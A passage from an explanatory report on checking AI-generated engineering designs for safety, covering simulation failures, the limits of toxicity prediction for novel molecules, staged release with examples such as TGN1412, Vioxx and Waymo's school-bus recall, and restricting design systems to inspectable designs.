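where p is the pressure and V the shear force for each meter of the wall's height. At a depth of 65 meters, a wall 5 meters wide has a force equal to the weight of about 160 tonnes on each end, for every meter of height. The result is exact however the concrete bends, because the two ends together have to hold back all the water.

NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, also simulated a simplified version of the wall. Engineers commonly find the shear force by adding up the stresses across the wall. When the model divided the wall into large blocks, this method gave a force in the wrong direction on one side of the section. Even with the smallest blocks, the answers from the two sides differed by about 20% of the true value. The forces at the corners of the blocks, from the same runs, gave the exact answer, so an engineer can take a wrong result from a simulation that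 also contains the correct one.

The designers of Sleipner A checked some results by hand, but the software selected which ones. It examined several thousand locations under several hundred loads and listed the critical locations for the engineers. Because it underestimated the force on the ends of the walls and overestimated their strength, it left them off the list. Collins and colleagues report that the costly formal quality assurance did not find the problem either.

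Gudmestad lists several warnings. An earlier platform, Statfjord A, had leaked at similar joints. The software manual advised against such blocks in highly stressed areas. The company that verified the design suggested a separate analysis of the critical regions, but Statoil did not approve it because the project was trying to save money.

Wackers, who interviewed engineers involved in the design, disputes that the error was easy to see. According to the handbook they used, blocks skewed by up to 45 degrees would give good results, and those in the walls were skewed by only 13 and 26. When the verifier raised concerns about irregular blocks, the team had two consultants review them. The team corrected some and judged the ones in these walls harmless. Wackers concludes that there was no error while the work was going on, and calls the loss "failure through optimization". He makes a convincing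 case that nobody broke a clear rule. But Gudmestad says the usual check with a simplified beam model was not carried out, and that check was available to the team before anyone knew the wall would crack.

Simulation could also have predicted the failure. A University of Toronto program later put it at 62 meters of water, close to the actual 65, though its users already knew where to look. Engineers designed the whole replacement platform by hand, using methods from the slide-rule era, before the new computer results were ready.

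They could do so because they could pick out a single wall and see what it had to hold back. For the printed exchanger, a hand calculation can confirm the total heat, the average outlet temperature and perhaps the stress in the outer casing, but not the flow in channel 613, and nobody knows whether that channel matters.

### What the equations leave out

Hartford and Sleipner A both failed because of forces that structural engineers knew well, and better models of the same kind would have shown the danger. But making a model more accurate does not help reviewers find a harm that the model does not include.

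When London's Millennium Bridge opened on June 10, 2000, it swayed sideways under the crowd, and it closed two days later. The engineers had allowed for the up-and-down force of footsteps, but they had not modeled how people on a slightly moving deck adjust their steps to keep their balance, which pushes the deck further. A finer simulation mesh or a more accurate value for the steel's stiffness would not have revealed the problem, because the model left out how people respond to the movement. The bridge reopened in February 2002, after engineers fitted dampers.

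A human-blind designer's simulation would have such gaps throughout. V&V 20 compares a simulated value, S, with a measured one, and this simulation has no S for burned skin, bacteria in a shower or the effect of dissolved metal on a child. These omissions would not appear in the comparison even if the simulation predicted the water heater's outlet temperature perfectly, so that the error E was zero at every flow rate.

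## Can toxicity be predicted for molecules unlike those already tested?

A reviewer can look up what copper does to a child, because doctors have studied it for a long time, but can't do the same for a new molecule. Suppose the design system proposes lining the exchanger's channels with a substance that nobody has made before, because limescale doesn't stick to it, and a little of the lining dissolves in the tap water. A laboratory can measure how much dissolves, but finding out whether that amount harms anyone could take years of tests.

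Chemists often start by estimating a molecule's toxicity from its structure, which is quicker than testing it. These estimates can be useful for molecules that resemble ones already tested, but they are much less reliable for unfamiliar molecules.

### From structure to toxicity

A structure-activity model predicts an effect of a molecule from its structure. To build one, chemists collect molecules with known test results and describe each with numbers called descriptors, such as its weight, how readily it dissolves in fat, or how many rings it contains. They then look for a formula that connects the descriptors to the results. A simple one is

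y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

where y is the toxicity, often on a logarithmic scale, the x's are the p descriptors and the b's are weights fitted to the data. A neural network replaces the sum with something more complicated. Other models consist of rules that experts have written. They search a molecule for structural alerts, which are groups of atoms known to cause a particular harm, for example by reacting with DNA.

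In 2004 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on five principles for using toxicity models in regulation. Developers should state exactly which effect the model predicts, describe the algorithm clearly, define the model's applicability domain (the range of molecules for which its predictions are considered reliable), report how well it performs and, if possible, explain the mechanism behind its predictions.

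Even a good model can still give a bad prediction for a particular molecule, so OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) adds four principles for individual predictions. The input must be correct, the molecule must lie within the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must fit the regulatory purpose. Assessors work through a checklist and rate the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high. The second edition (2024) adds a form for reporting results that combine several predictions.

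Under the framework, assessors should not consider a prediction further without a good reason if the molecule is clearly outside the domain. The framework also warns that when a model built on alerts finds none, the molecule may be harmless or may contain a group of atoms that the model has no information about, and the output can look the same in both cases.

### Ways to draw the boundary

The OECD does not prescribe a method for defining the domain. The simplest method is to record the lowest and highest value of each descriptor among the training molecules and accept any molecule within all of these ranges. However, this also accepts combinations of values that no training molecule has. For example, if the training molecules are either small and water-soluble or large and oily, a large, water-soluble molecule passes even though it resembles none of them.

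Developers can instead measure the distance to the nearest training molecules. One common measure of similarity counts the fragments that two molecules share:

T = c / (a + b − c)

where a and b are the numbers of fragments in each molecule and c the number they have in common. Two molecules with 20 fragments each, 15 of them shared, have a similarity of 15/25, or 0.6. The developers decide how much similarity is enough.

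For formulas like the weighted sum above, many developers use leverage, which measures how far a molecule lies from the center of the training data and takes into account how the descriptors vary together:

h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x

Here x is the column of the new molecule's descriptors, with a 1 added for the constant b₀. X is a table with one such row for each training molecule, and the prime means swapping rows and columns. The average leverage of n training molecules is (p + 1)/n, and the usual warning limit is three times that:

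h* = 3(p + 1)/n

With 300 molecules and 5 descriptors, the limit is 3 × 6/300 = 0.06. If the descriptors are uncorrelated, the formula simplifies to h = (1 + Σz²)/n, where z is the number of standard deviations by which each descriptor differs from its average. A molecule that is three standard deviations from the average on one descriptor and average on the rest has a leverage of 10/300, or 0.033, and passes. A molecule that is two standard deviations from the average on all five has a leverage of 21/300, or 0.07, and fails, although no single descriptor is very unusual.

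The limit is a convention, and developers choose different ones. NovaMechanics' *Applicability Domain (APD) based on the extent of extrapolation* leaves out the extra 1, which would lower the limit in this example to 0.05. By default, Way2Drug sets the limit at the 99th percentile of the training molecules' leverages. A small training set can make the limit very loose. *An integrated quantitative structure and mechanism of action-activity relationship model* has a limit of 0.438 for predicting how strongly chemicals bind to a protein in human blood. If that limit comes from the usual formula, the training set had only about seven molecules for each fitted weight.

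Leverage is also a poor guide to how wrong a prediction will be. In ordinary regression, the standard error of a new prediction is proportional to √(1 + h), where h is the leverage, so it is only 3% larger at a leverage of 0.06 than at zero. But this assumes the fitted formula still holds so far from the data, and the molecule was flagged because nobody knows whether it does.

Ensemble disagreement works with any kind of model. Developers train several models on different samples of the data, or with different methods, and treat a molecule as unfamiliar if the predictions vary widely. Agreement is weaker evidence that a molecule is familiar, because models trained on the same molecules can all fail to predict an effect that none of those molecules has, much as reviewers who use the same hazard program miss the same hazards.

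Conformal prediction uses past errors to attach a range to each prediction. Developers set aside, say, 99 tested molecules, predict their toxicity and sort the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, they report every new prediction as plus or minus 0.8, or a factor of about six either way. On average, at least 90% of these ranges will contain the true value. When a model only sorts molecules into toxic and nontoxic, the method can return both labels if the molecule plausibly fits either group, or neither if it fits badly with both. The 90% guarantee requires the new molecules to come from the same population as the 99, so it doesn't cover a molecule chosen because it is different.

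### Inside the domain and still wrong

A molecule can pass all of these checks and still be far more toxic than predicted. A small change in structure can cause a large change in effect, which chemists call an activity cliff.

Acetic acid gives vinegar its taste. Replacing one of its hydrogen atoms with fluorine produces fluoroacetic acid, whose sodium salt is a potent poison for rats and other mammals. The body turns it into a substance that blocks an enzyme cells need to release energy. Lengthening the molecule by one carbon atom removes most of the toxicity. Adding another carbon atom restores it, and this pattern continues as the chain grows. The body shortens such chains two carbon atoms at a time, so those with an even number end up as fluoroacetic acid.

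Suppose the training data include the versions with three, five and seven carbon atoms, which are all fairly harmless. The one with four lies between two of them in weight, solubility and nearly every other common descriptor. It has low leverage and close neighbors, and the models in an ensemble would probably all predict that it is harmless. A conformal range wouldn't reliably help either, because a range guaranteed to contain the true value 90% of the time on average can still miss it at the cliffs.

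A descriptor that records whether a chain is even or odd would solve the problem, but someone would have to know about the metabolism to add it. The OECD asks for extra justification when a model predicts no hazard for a substance that the body is known to turn into something hazardous. It also warns that a general similarity score may not be enough, because a fragment that matters greatly for one effect can be irrelevant to another, and sometimes two fragments are dangerous only together.

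### How accurate the models are

The largest recent comparison of familiar and unfamiliar molecules, *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025), covers chemistry in general. It tested 15 models on ten properties, such as density and heat capacity. For each property, it withheld the molecules with the rarest values, mostly very high or very low, along with some ordinary molecules, and trained the models on the rest. On average, the best model's error was about three times as large on the molecules with rare values as on the ordinary ones, and no model did well on all ten properties.

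The table shows how many times larger the average error was on the withheld molecules for two groups of models.

| Property | Models given a 3D structure | Models given the structure as text |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| Heat of formation | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Dipole moment | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Heat capacity | 7.3 | 6.1 |

The text-based models had larger errors on all four properties, for both kinds of molecules. Some had first trained on large collections of molecules without property data, which reduced their errors on ordinary molecules by 12 to 35% but made no significant difference on the withheld ones.

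None of these properties is toxicity, and a molecule with an extreme property can still have a familiar structure. Many of the models correctly placed a molecule near one end of the scale but still predicted a value within the range of their training data. A toxicity model that made the same error would underestimate the toxicity of molecules more poisonous than any in its data.

The best-known benchmark for toxicity is the Tox21 challenge, which US government agencies ran in 2014 and 2015. Entrants predicted twelve effects that laboratories had measured in test systems. They had 12,060 molecules for training and were scored on 647 test molecules, many with no close relatives in the training set. The winner, a group of neural networks called DeepTox, scored 0.846. This score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing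 would give 0.5.

Ten years later, Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues (2025) ran newer methods on the original test in *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery*. Six methods trained on the task or supplied with examples from it scored between 0.807 and 0.844, and none beat the old winner. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with no specific training for the task, scored 0.703. The researchers say only that progress is unclear, and stronger models have appeared since.

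If the model's outputs for active and inactive molecules follow bell curves of equal width, then even with a score of 0.846, a company that wants to catch 90% of the active molecules must also reject about 44% of the inactive ones. With a score of 0.703, it would reject about 70% of the inactive ones.

Ebner and colleagues also found that later benchmarks had altered the data. About a third of the original results are missing because laboratories did not run every test on every molecule. One widely used version apparently replaced the gaps with zeros, the code for an inactive molecule, so any model trained on it learned to treat untested molecules as harmless.

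### What regulators accept

Regulators already accept a computed result in place of a laboratory test for one narrow question, whether an impurity in a drug is mutagenic. Drugs contain traces of chemicals left over from manufacturing, and a few of these might damage DNA and cause cancer. M7, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies, lets a manufacturer assess such an impurity with two models, one based on expert rules and the other on statistics. If neither model finds a structural alert, a chemical feature associated with mutations, the manufacturer can treat the impurity as not mutagenic.

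According to ICH, this is an appropriate first evaluation for an impurity if patients take in no more than 1 milligram of it a day. If a model finds an alert, the manufacturer can run the Ames test, which checks whether the impurity causes mutations in bacteria, or keep patients' intake below a level considered to carry negligible risk. The Ames result overrules the prediction.

*Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment*, written while M7 was still a draft, reports two surveys of drug companies. At every company, at least 78% of the molecules that the main system cleared were not mutagenic, and an expert's review often raised this to more than 90%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what fraction of all the molecules were mutagenic. If one in five were, a model that cleared everything would have been right 80% of the time. Requiring two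 kinds of model helps if they make different mistakes, but both probably draw on many of the same published tests.

Still, M7 seems a sensible use of these models. The doses are tiny, chemists understand how many of these substances react with DNA, and the Ames test can settle doubts relatively quickly. A new lining for a water heater has none of these advantages. Its makers need to know about every kind of harm it could cause to people who may drink the water for decades.

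In April 2025, the US FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* proposed making animal studies the exception within three to five years and replacing them with human cells, miniature organs on chips and computer models. The plan starts with monoclonal antibodies, which are large engineered proteins, and later extends to new small molecules. At first, companies would submit the new kinds of data alongside animal data. The FDA also intends to track how often new toxic effects first appear in people, which would be a good test of the policy.

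Draft guidance that followed in March 2026 covers what decision a method should inform, how relevant the method is to human biology, how reliable it is and whether it suits the purpose. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA, NIH pledge more flexibility and $150M investment for animal testing alternatives*, officials said that a company can support an application with a method that has not been formally validated.

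On September 21, FDA (2026) issued a rule that changes the term "animal" tests to "nonclinical" tests throughout its drug regulations. The rule doesn't ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) gives the effective date as February 4, 2027, unless significant objections lead the agency to withdraw the rule. The agency also published a database of 25 cases in which it had reviewed non-animal methods, and warned that a listing is not general approval.

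### Animals are imperfect models too

The best argument for predicting toxicity with software is that animal testing is also unreliable. The FDA says that more than 90% of drugs that seem safe and effective in animals never win approval, mostly because they turn out to be unsafe or ineffective in people. Aspirin might not have passed animal tests. The antibody TGN1412 appeared safe in monkeys but caused a life-threatening immune reaction in human volunteers. Software is also fast and cheap enough to check every impurity in a product and every substance the body might turn it into, which no company could do with animals.

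The 90% figure is weaker evidence against animal tests than it seems, because it includes drugs that were safe but didn't work. It also counts only drugs that had passed animal tests, so it doesn't show how many dangerous ones those tests screened out. Replacing animals with software doesn't necessarily remove the problem, since a model trained on results from rats can at best predict what would happen to a rat.

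Like drug trials, animal tests can reveal hazards that no one specified in advance, because a rat that stops eating or loses its balance shows that something is wrong. A structure-activity model predicts only the effects its developers chose. A model trained on Tox21, for example, predicts twelve effects. National Law Review notes that the FDA's new rule also leaves a role for animal tests where harm arises from interactions between organs.

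Both sides of this argument mostly discuss drugs for which researchers have some relevant experience. For example, because researchers had seen the immune reaction to TGN1412, they could develop tests on human blood cells that can detect this kind of reaction.

### Molecules proposed because they are new

A human-blind design system can't contain a toxicity model, because that would be a model of human bodies. Someone else has to check its designs for toxicity afterward, which at least makes the check fairly independent.

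The toxicity model's check becomes less independent if the developers keep sending back flagged molecules until one passes, as with the rejected transit plans. Putting predicted toxicity directly into the design system's objective would be worse, because the search would favor molecules whose toxicity the model underestimates.

The developers could also restrict the system to the applicability domain. They would get better predictions but fewer new ideas, and they would still face activity cliffs. If the lining works so well because it is unlike any known substance, this restriction would exclude it.

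A domain check can therefore mark a molecule as unknown but cannot show that it is safe, and reviewers need to see that difference. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 linings, and 900 of them are outside the domain, including 180 that are toxic. If the program reports "no alerts found" for the 900, a hurried reviewer might pass them all. Reporting "no prediction possible" instead would make clear that nobody has checked them.

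Laboratories can improve a model's predictions for unfamiliar molecules by testing some of them and retraining the model on the results. When Antoniuk and colleagues added some of the extreme molecules to a model's training data, its predictions for the remaining ones improved on seven of eight properties. The improvement was sizable even when the added molecules made up only about 4% of the data. But the researchers already had calculated values for these properties, and they added as many as 5,000 molecules. For toxicity, someone would have to make and test each added molecule, and the results would cover only the effects they tested for.

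A company that wanted to use the lining would have to test it directly, on cells and probably on animals. Even if it passed, its effects on people would be untested until a household drank the water.

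## Can staged release catch what review missed?

A staged release is a planned experiment in which a company gives a product to a small group of people, watches for harm, and decides whether to stop or continue with a larger group. The method suits untraceable designs because nobody has to understand the product or guess what might go wrong. But it often finds a hazard only after someone gets hurt, and it can miss harms that are rare, slow or easy to blame on something else.

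Drug companies have the most experience with staged release. In phase 1, they give a new drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, mainly to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to a few thousand patients. If regulators approve the drug, post-market surveillance begins, which means collecting and analyzing reports of harm after a product is on sale.

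### Six volunteers in one morning

On March 13, 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero had designed to activate immune cells. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks, according to *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010). The men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of that dose. All six soon had a severe reaction in which their immune cells released large amounts of inflammatory signals. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that they were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours and that all survived. *Living in LALA land?* adds that some had permanent injuries.

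Scientists took about six years to work out why the animal tests had not predicted the reaction. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* traces it to a type of immune memory cell. These cells carry the antibody's target in people but not in the monkeys, which nobody knew in 2006.

One volunteer would have revealed the danger as well as six did. The investigators left too little time between infusions to see side effects, and Attarwala writes that the first man was already ill when the sixth received the drug. They also had some warning, since levels of the inflammatory signals had risen moderately in the monkeys and TeGenero had mentioned the possibility of such a reaction in its own brochure.

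The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published its first guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007, in response to the TGN1412 trial, as van Gerven and Bonelli recount. Investigators now usually treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the others. When they choose the first dose, they consider the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, not only what animals tolerated.

Treating one person first works best for a harm that appears quickly in almost everyone. If a reaction affects one person in ten, a single volunteer has a 10% chance of revealing it, while six have a 47% chance. Investigators must also stop when something goes wrong. In January 2016, a volunteer in a trial in Rennes, France, went to the hospital in the evening, and the next morning staff gave the other five in his group another dose. He died, and all five were hospitalized. The Pharmaceutical Journal's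 *EMA publishes revised guidelines to reduce risk in first-in-human clinical trials* names this trial as the reason EMA revised its guideline on such trials. The revision took effect in February 2018 and, according to EMA's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials*, covers dose increases, maximum doses and criteria for stopping a study.

### How many users it takes to see a harm

After the first few volunteers, the size of the group limits what researchers can find. The calculation behind the zero-failure bound gives a group of 3,000 users only a 26% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects one user in 10,000. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 users.

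A few cases may be enough to reveal a hazard if the illness is very unusual. In 1961, doctors linked the sedative thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, partly because they had hardly ever seen such births. But by then the drug had been on sale in West Germany for four years, and it harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide.

A common illness is harder to trace to a product because many people would get it anyway. Researchers have to compare users with similar people who don't use the product. To detect a rise in yearly risk from p to q, they need about

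n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

people in each group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the product has no effect in either direction. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The table starts from an illness that strikes 1% of people a year.

| Yearly risk among users | People needed in each group | Extra cases a year per million users |
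|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,300 | 10,000 |
| 1.5% | 7,700 | 5,000 |
| 1.2% | 43,000 | 2,000 |
| 1.1% | 163,000 | 1,000 |

A large phase 3 trial could detect the first of these increases, but few trials before approval are big enough to detect the second, let alone the others. If a product used by ten million people raised their annual risk of illness from 1% to 1.2%, it would cause 20,000 extra illnesses a year, and a trial of ordinary size would probably miss the effect.

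### Five years of Vioxx

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among the older people who often take painkillers for arthritis. The FDA approved it in May 1999, after about 5,000 people had taken it in trials without an apparent increase in heart attacks.

In November 2000, researchers published a trial of 8,076 patients that compared a high dose of Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller. About 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and the trial couldn't show whether this was true because it had no placebo group. Merck added the result to the label in April 2002 and kept selling Vioxx.

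A later trial, which did use a placebo, tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colons of 2,586 people. Each year, 1.50 of every 100 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 0.78 of every 100 on the placebo. This is close to the doubling in the first row of the table. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the formula requires about 3,400 people in each group, followed for a year. Each group contributed a little over 3,000 patient-years, so the trial's chance was slightly below 80%. Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004, more than five years after its approval.

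About 20 million Americans had taken the drug by then. David Graham, a drug safety researcher at the FDA, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because it applies risks from trials to the whole country. A placebo trial of ordinary size was enough to show the heart risk, and Merck could have run one before selling the drug.

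### How the news of a harm travels

Most surveillance of drugs and devices begins with spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies submit when they suspect a product has hurt someone. The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard* explains that these reports don't show how many people use a product, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them alone. The number of reports can also jump after news coverage, even if the product hasn't become more dangerous.

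Most harms are never reported. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that had measured the share of drug reactions that went unreported. The median was 94%, and 85% in studies of serious reactions. If a share r of injuries gets reported, an average of 1/r people will have been hurt by the time the first report arrives. A water heater company that learns of only 15% of scalds would therefore receive its first report after about seven scalds.

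Companies don't always report properly either. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study of 6,308 summary reports, in which device makers can bundle many events. More than half arrived after the 30-day deadline, and mistakes in the forms led to an undercount of 11,902 events. The FDA allowed some companies to file summary reports, according to Kenner (2026) in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*.

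A registry supplies the missing number of users by recording everyone who receives a product. Australia's registry of hip replacements exposed problems with the ASR, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal socket, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy. DePuy began selling the ASR in 2003. The FDA cleared a version in 2005 without requiring a clinical trial, because it considered the hip similar enough to earlier ones. The metal surfaces could shed cobalt and chromium as they rubbed together, which damaged the surrounding tissue.

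By 2007, the Australian registry showed that unusually many patients with an ASR hip implant needed another operation. DePuy withdrew the implant from Australia in December 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after about 93,000 people had received one. In England and Wales, about one in eight patients with the implant needed another operation within five years.

By the formula above, a registry needs only about 430 people in each group to detect an increase from 5% to 10%. But the hips took years to fail, and the worldwide recall came about three years after the problem appeared in the Australian data. The recall also couldn't undo patients' exposure, because removing an implant takes another operation.

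Active surveillance can begin before anyone suspects a product. The FDA's Sentinel system searches the electronic health data of at least 100 million people, so its analysts can compare users of a drug with similar patients. The FDA counts 784 completed analyses since 2016, which contributed to 12 drug label changes and one withdrawal. Sentinel can't answer every question, and the FDA attributes most of the gaps to limits in insurance claims data and its methods.

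The FDA has changed parts of this system since 2025. In March 2026 it launched a single platform to replace seven databases, which together had received about 6 million reports a year, and it planned to publish reports immediately instead of quarterly. The platform makes harms easier to look up, but Mondaq's *FDA in Flux* (2026) notes that the rules on what people must report are the same. The agency also plans to move Sentinel's data to a central platform, and in 2026 it proposed a temporary contract to prevent a lapse in service. RAPS's *Tarver* reports that the agency's device center lost staff in the 2025 layoffs and was still hiring replacements in October 2026.

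Good surveillance matters for medical devices because reviewers can't easily tell which ones will cause trouble. According to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved during one decade went on to have serious recalls, and the recalled devices shared no consistent characteristics.

A water heater would get less scrutiny than any of these products, because insurance claims don't record which heater a patient has at home and no registry follows the people who use it.

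### Driverless cars and school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, has expanded in stages, much as a drug company does with a new drug. It began in a few areas with people behind the wheel, then removed the drivers and added cities. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles without a driver, which included two collisions serious enough for a police report. By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million miles.

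By Waymo's own calculation, its cars had about three crashes with serious injuries over that distance, where human drivers would have had about 58. The company acknowledges that no perfect comparison with human drivers exists, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily. Waymo could not have shown this difference in the first million miles, because human drivers in these areas have only 0.21 such crashes per million miles. Even with no such crashes, it would have needed about 14 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its cars did better.

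A good record for earlier software did not prevent a new hazard from appearing in an update. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars now stopped for a school bus, concluded that they were in its way, and drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives the company's account:

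| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives the software |
| September 22 | A car passes a school bus in the first known case |
| October | Engineers identify the cause |
| October 30 | A safety committee decides to send out a correction early |
| November 5–17 | All 3,067 affected vehicles receive the correction in steps |
| December 10 | Waymo submits the recall report |

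None of these cars hit anyone, so the fault would not have shown up in injury statistics. Waymo found the first case by monitoring its fleet. In Austin, cameras on school buses also recorded violations (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Counting near misses usually reveals a fault sooner than waiting for injuries, but someone has to know what a near miss looks like.

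The correction apparently did not fully solve the problem. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the recall had been adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after the recall. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

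Waymo could also have gone back a stage. Austin's school district asked it to stop driving while school buses were running, but the company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo said its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had passed Austin's buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. This may be a good reason to allow driverless cars in general, but it is a weaker reason to run them during school hours while a known fault remains. The company was more cautious in spring 2026, when it found that its cars might drive into flooded lanes on fast roads. It tightened the weather limits on where and when they could drive while it worked on a permanent fix.

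A stage also reveals only problems that arise under the conditions it includes. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic during a large power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. The company had already driven tens of millions of miles in and around the city.

### Harms that pass through every stage

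The school-bus fault met most of the conditions that make staged release work well. It appeared within weeks, cameras showed which car was responsible, witnesses had reason to report it, and Waymo owned every vehicle and could change its software. A water heater that scalds people could meet the same conditions if its maker stays in touch with the first households to use it and can shut the heater off. Staged release also needs someone willing to stop it, and regulators were unwilling to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash.

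Staged release fails when illness appears long after exposure. In an early test of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks with no obvious liver damage. In the next trial, a patient's liver suddenly began to fail in the 13th week. The investigators stopped the drug for everyone, but Attarwala reports that five patients died and two others survived only because they received liver transplants. The harm could no longer be stopped even before most of the patients felt ill.

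A delayed hazard reaches many more people when a release grows quickly. Suppose a company installs its new heater in 100 homes and doubles the total every month. If the lining takes a year to make anyone ill, more than 400,000 homes will have the heater by the time the first person falls sick. The company could wait longer between stages, but it doesn't know how long to wait for a hazard it hasn't identified.

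Diffuse exposure spreads a small risk over so many people that no one can trace a particular case to the product. If the lining raised the risk of a common illness from 1% to 1.1% a year, doctors would see only patients with a familiar disease. Even if the company suspected the lining, it would have to follow 163,000 users and as many non-users for a year to detect the increase.

Harm to bystanders is easy to overlook because bystanders don't appear on any customer list. NHTSA requires driverless car companies to report crashes that injure anyone, including pedestrians. No similar rule would alert a heater company if its exhaust made a neighbor ill.

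Some releases can't be reversed. Refrigerants called CFCs came into use around 1930 as replacements for toxic and flammable gases, and they seemed very safe to the households that used them. No trial in those homes, however long, would have revealed the main problem. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted from chemistry, rather than from injury counts, that CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. By then the gases had spread around the world, and some of them last about a century.

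### Using people as detectors

Even when staged release works, it detects hazards by exposing the first users to them. The usual defense is that a company that skips the stages exposes everyone. If a heater injures one household in 100, a first stage of 300 homes would cause about three injuries on average, with a 95% chance of at least one, while a release to a million homes could cause 10,000. This is a strong argument about total harm, but it doesn't settle whether the people in those 300 homes agreed to the risk.

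The men who took TGN1412 knew they were in an experiment, and the company running the trial paid them. Most people who buy a new appliance assume someone has already made sure it is safe, and the children boarding buses in Austin had no choice about the cars around them. A company could ask early users for consent, pay them, promise to cover their medical costs and say publicly which results would make it stop the release. With an untraceable design, it would also have to tell them that nobody knows how the product works. Users still couldn't judge the danger well, because nobody could say what they might be exposed to.

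Choosing who uses the design first is also difficult. It seems wrong to start with babies or frail elderly people, so a company would probably choose healthy adults. But healthy adults can jump away from hot water and may tolerate a substance that harms a child, so a first stage without injuries would be little evidence that the design is safe for the people at greatest risk. The company can test for scalding with a thermometer, but it has no such test for a hazard that nobody has identified, so some family with a baby eventually has to be the first to use the design.

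## Should AI designers be limited to designs people can inspect?

A family with a baby would face less uncertainty about their new heater if reviewers could follow how it works. Developers could try to ensure this by restricting the design system to designs that people can inspect. Many engineering fields already restrict designers, often to make products easier to build or approve. Some of these restrictions would probably make an AI's designs safer with little loss of performance. Others could eliminate much of the performance that was the reason for using an AI.

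### How a restriction changes the search

Software that designs a heat exchanger without restrictions can put metal or fluid at any point in a block. A restriction changes which designs the software can reach, or how it scores them.

| Restriction | Effect on the search | Example in a water heater |
|---|---|---|
| Approved materials and components | The software picks from a list | Copper or stainless steel, but no new lining |
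| Parametric template | The software varies a few numbers in a fixed layout | The number, length and width of parallel tubes |
| Design grammar | The software builds every design from permitted steps | Split a tube, add a fin, rejoin two tubes |
| Prescriptive code | The software discards designs without a required feature | A mixing valve at the outlet |
| Manufacturing rules | The software discards shapes that a factory can't make reliably | No wall thinner than half a millimeter |
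| Complexity penalty | Complicated designs get a worse score | Each extra channel costs points |
| Legibility training | Developers reward answers that a weaker checker can judge | Calculations that a smaller model can verify |

Templates drastically reduce the number of possible designs. *HFORD* (2026) uses them for on-chip transformers, which are coils of metal that pass a signal between circuits. A design consists of a line width from 2.2 to 10 micrometers, a spacing from 1.5 to 10, one to three turns, and two numbers that describe how the coil deviates from a regular shape. Varying these values in steps of 0.1 gives about a million designs, and an engineer would recognize all of them as coils. A free-form grid of 18 by 18 pixels allows 2³²⁴ designs, or about 3 × 10⁹⁷.

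A grammar allows more variety, but being able to read the instructions for building a design doesn't guarantee that people can understand how it works. NASA's ST5 antenna came from simple wire-bending instructions, yet its developers didn't explain the purpose of each bend.

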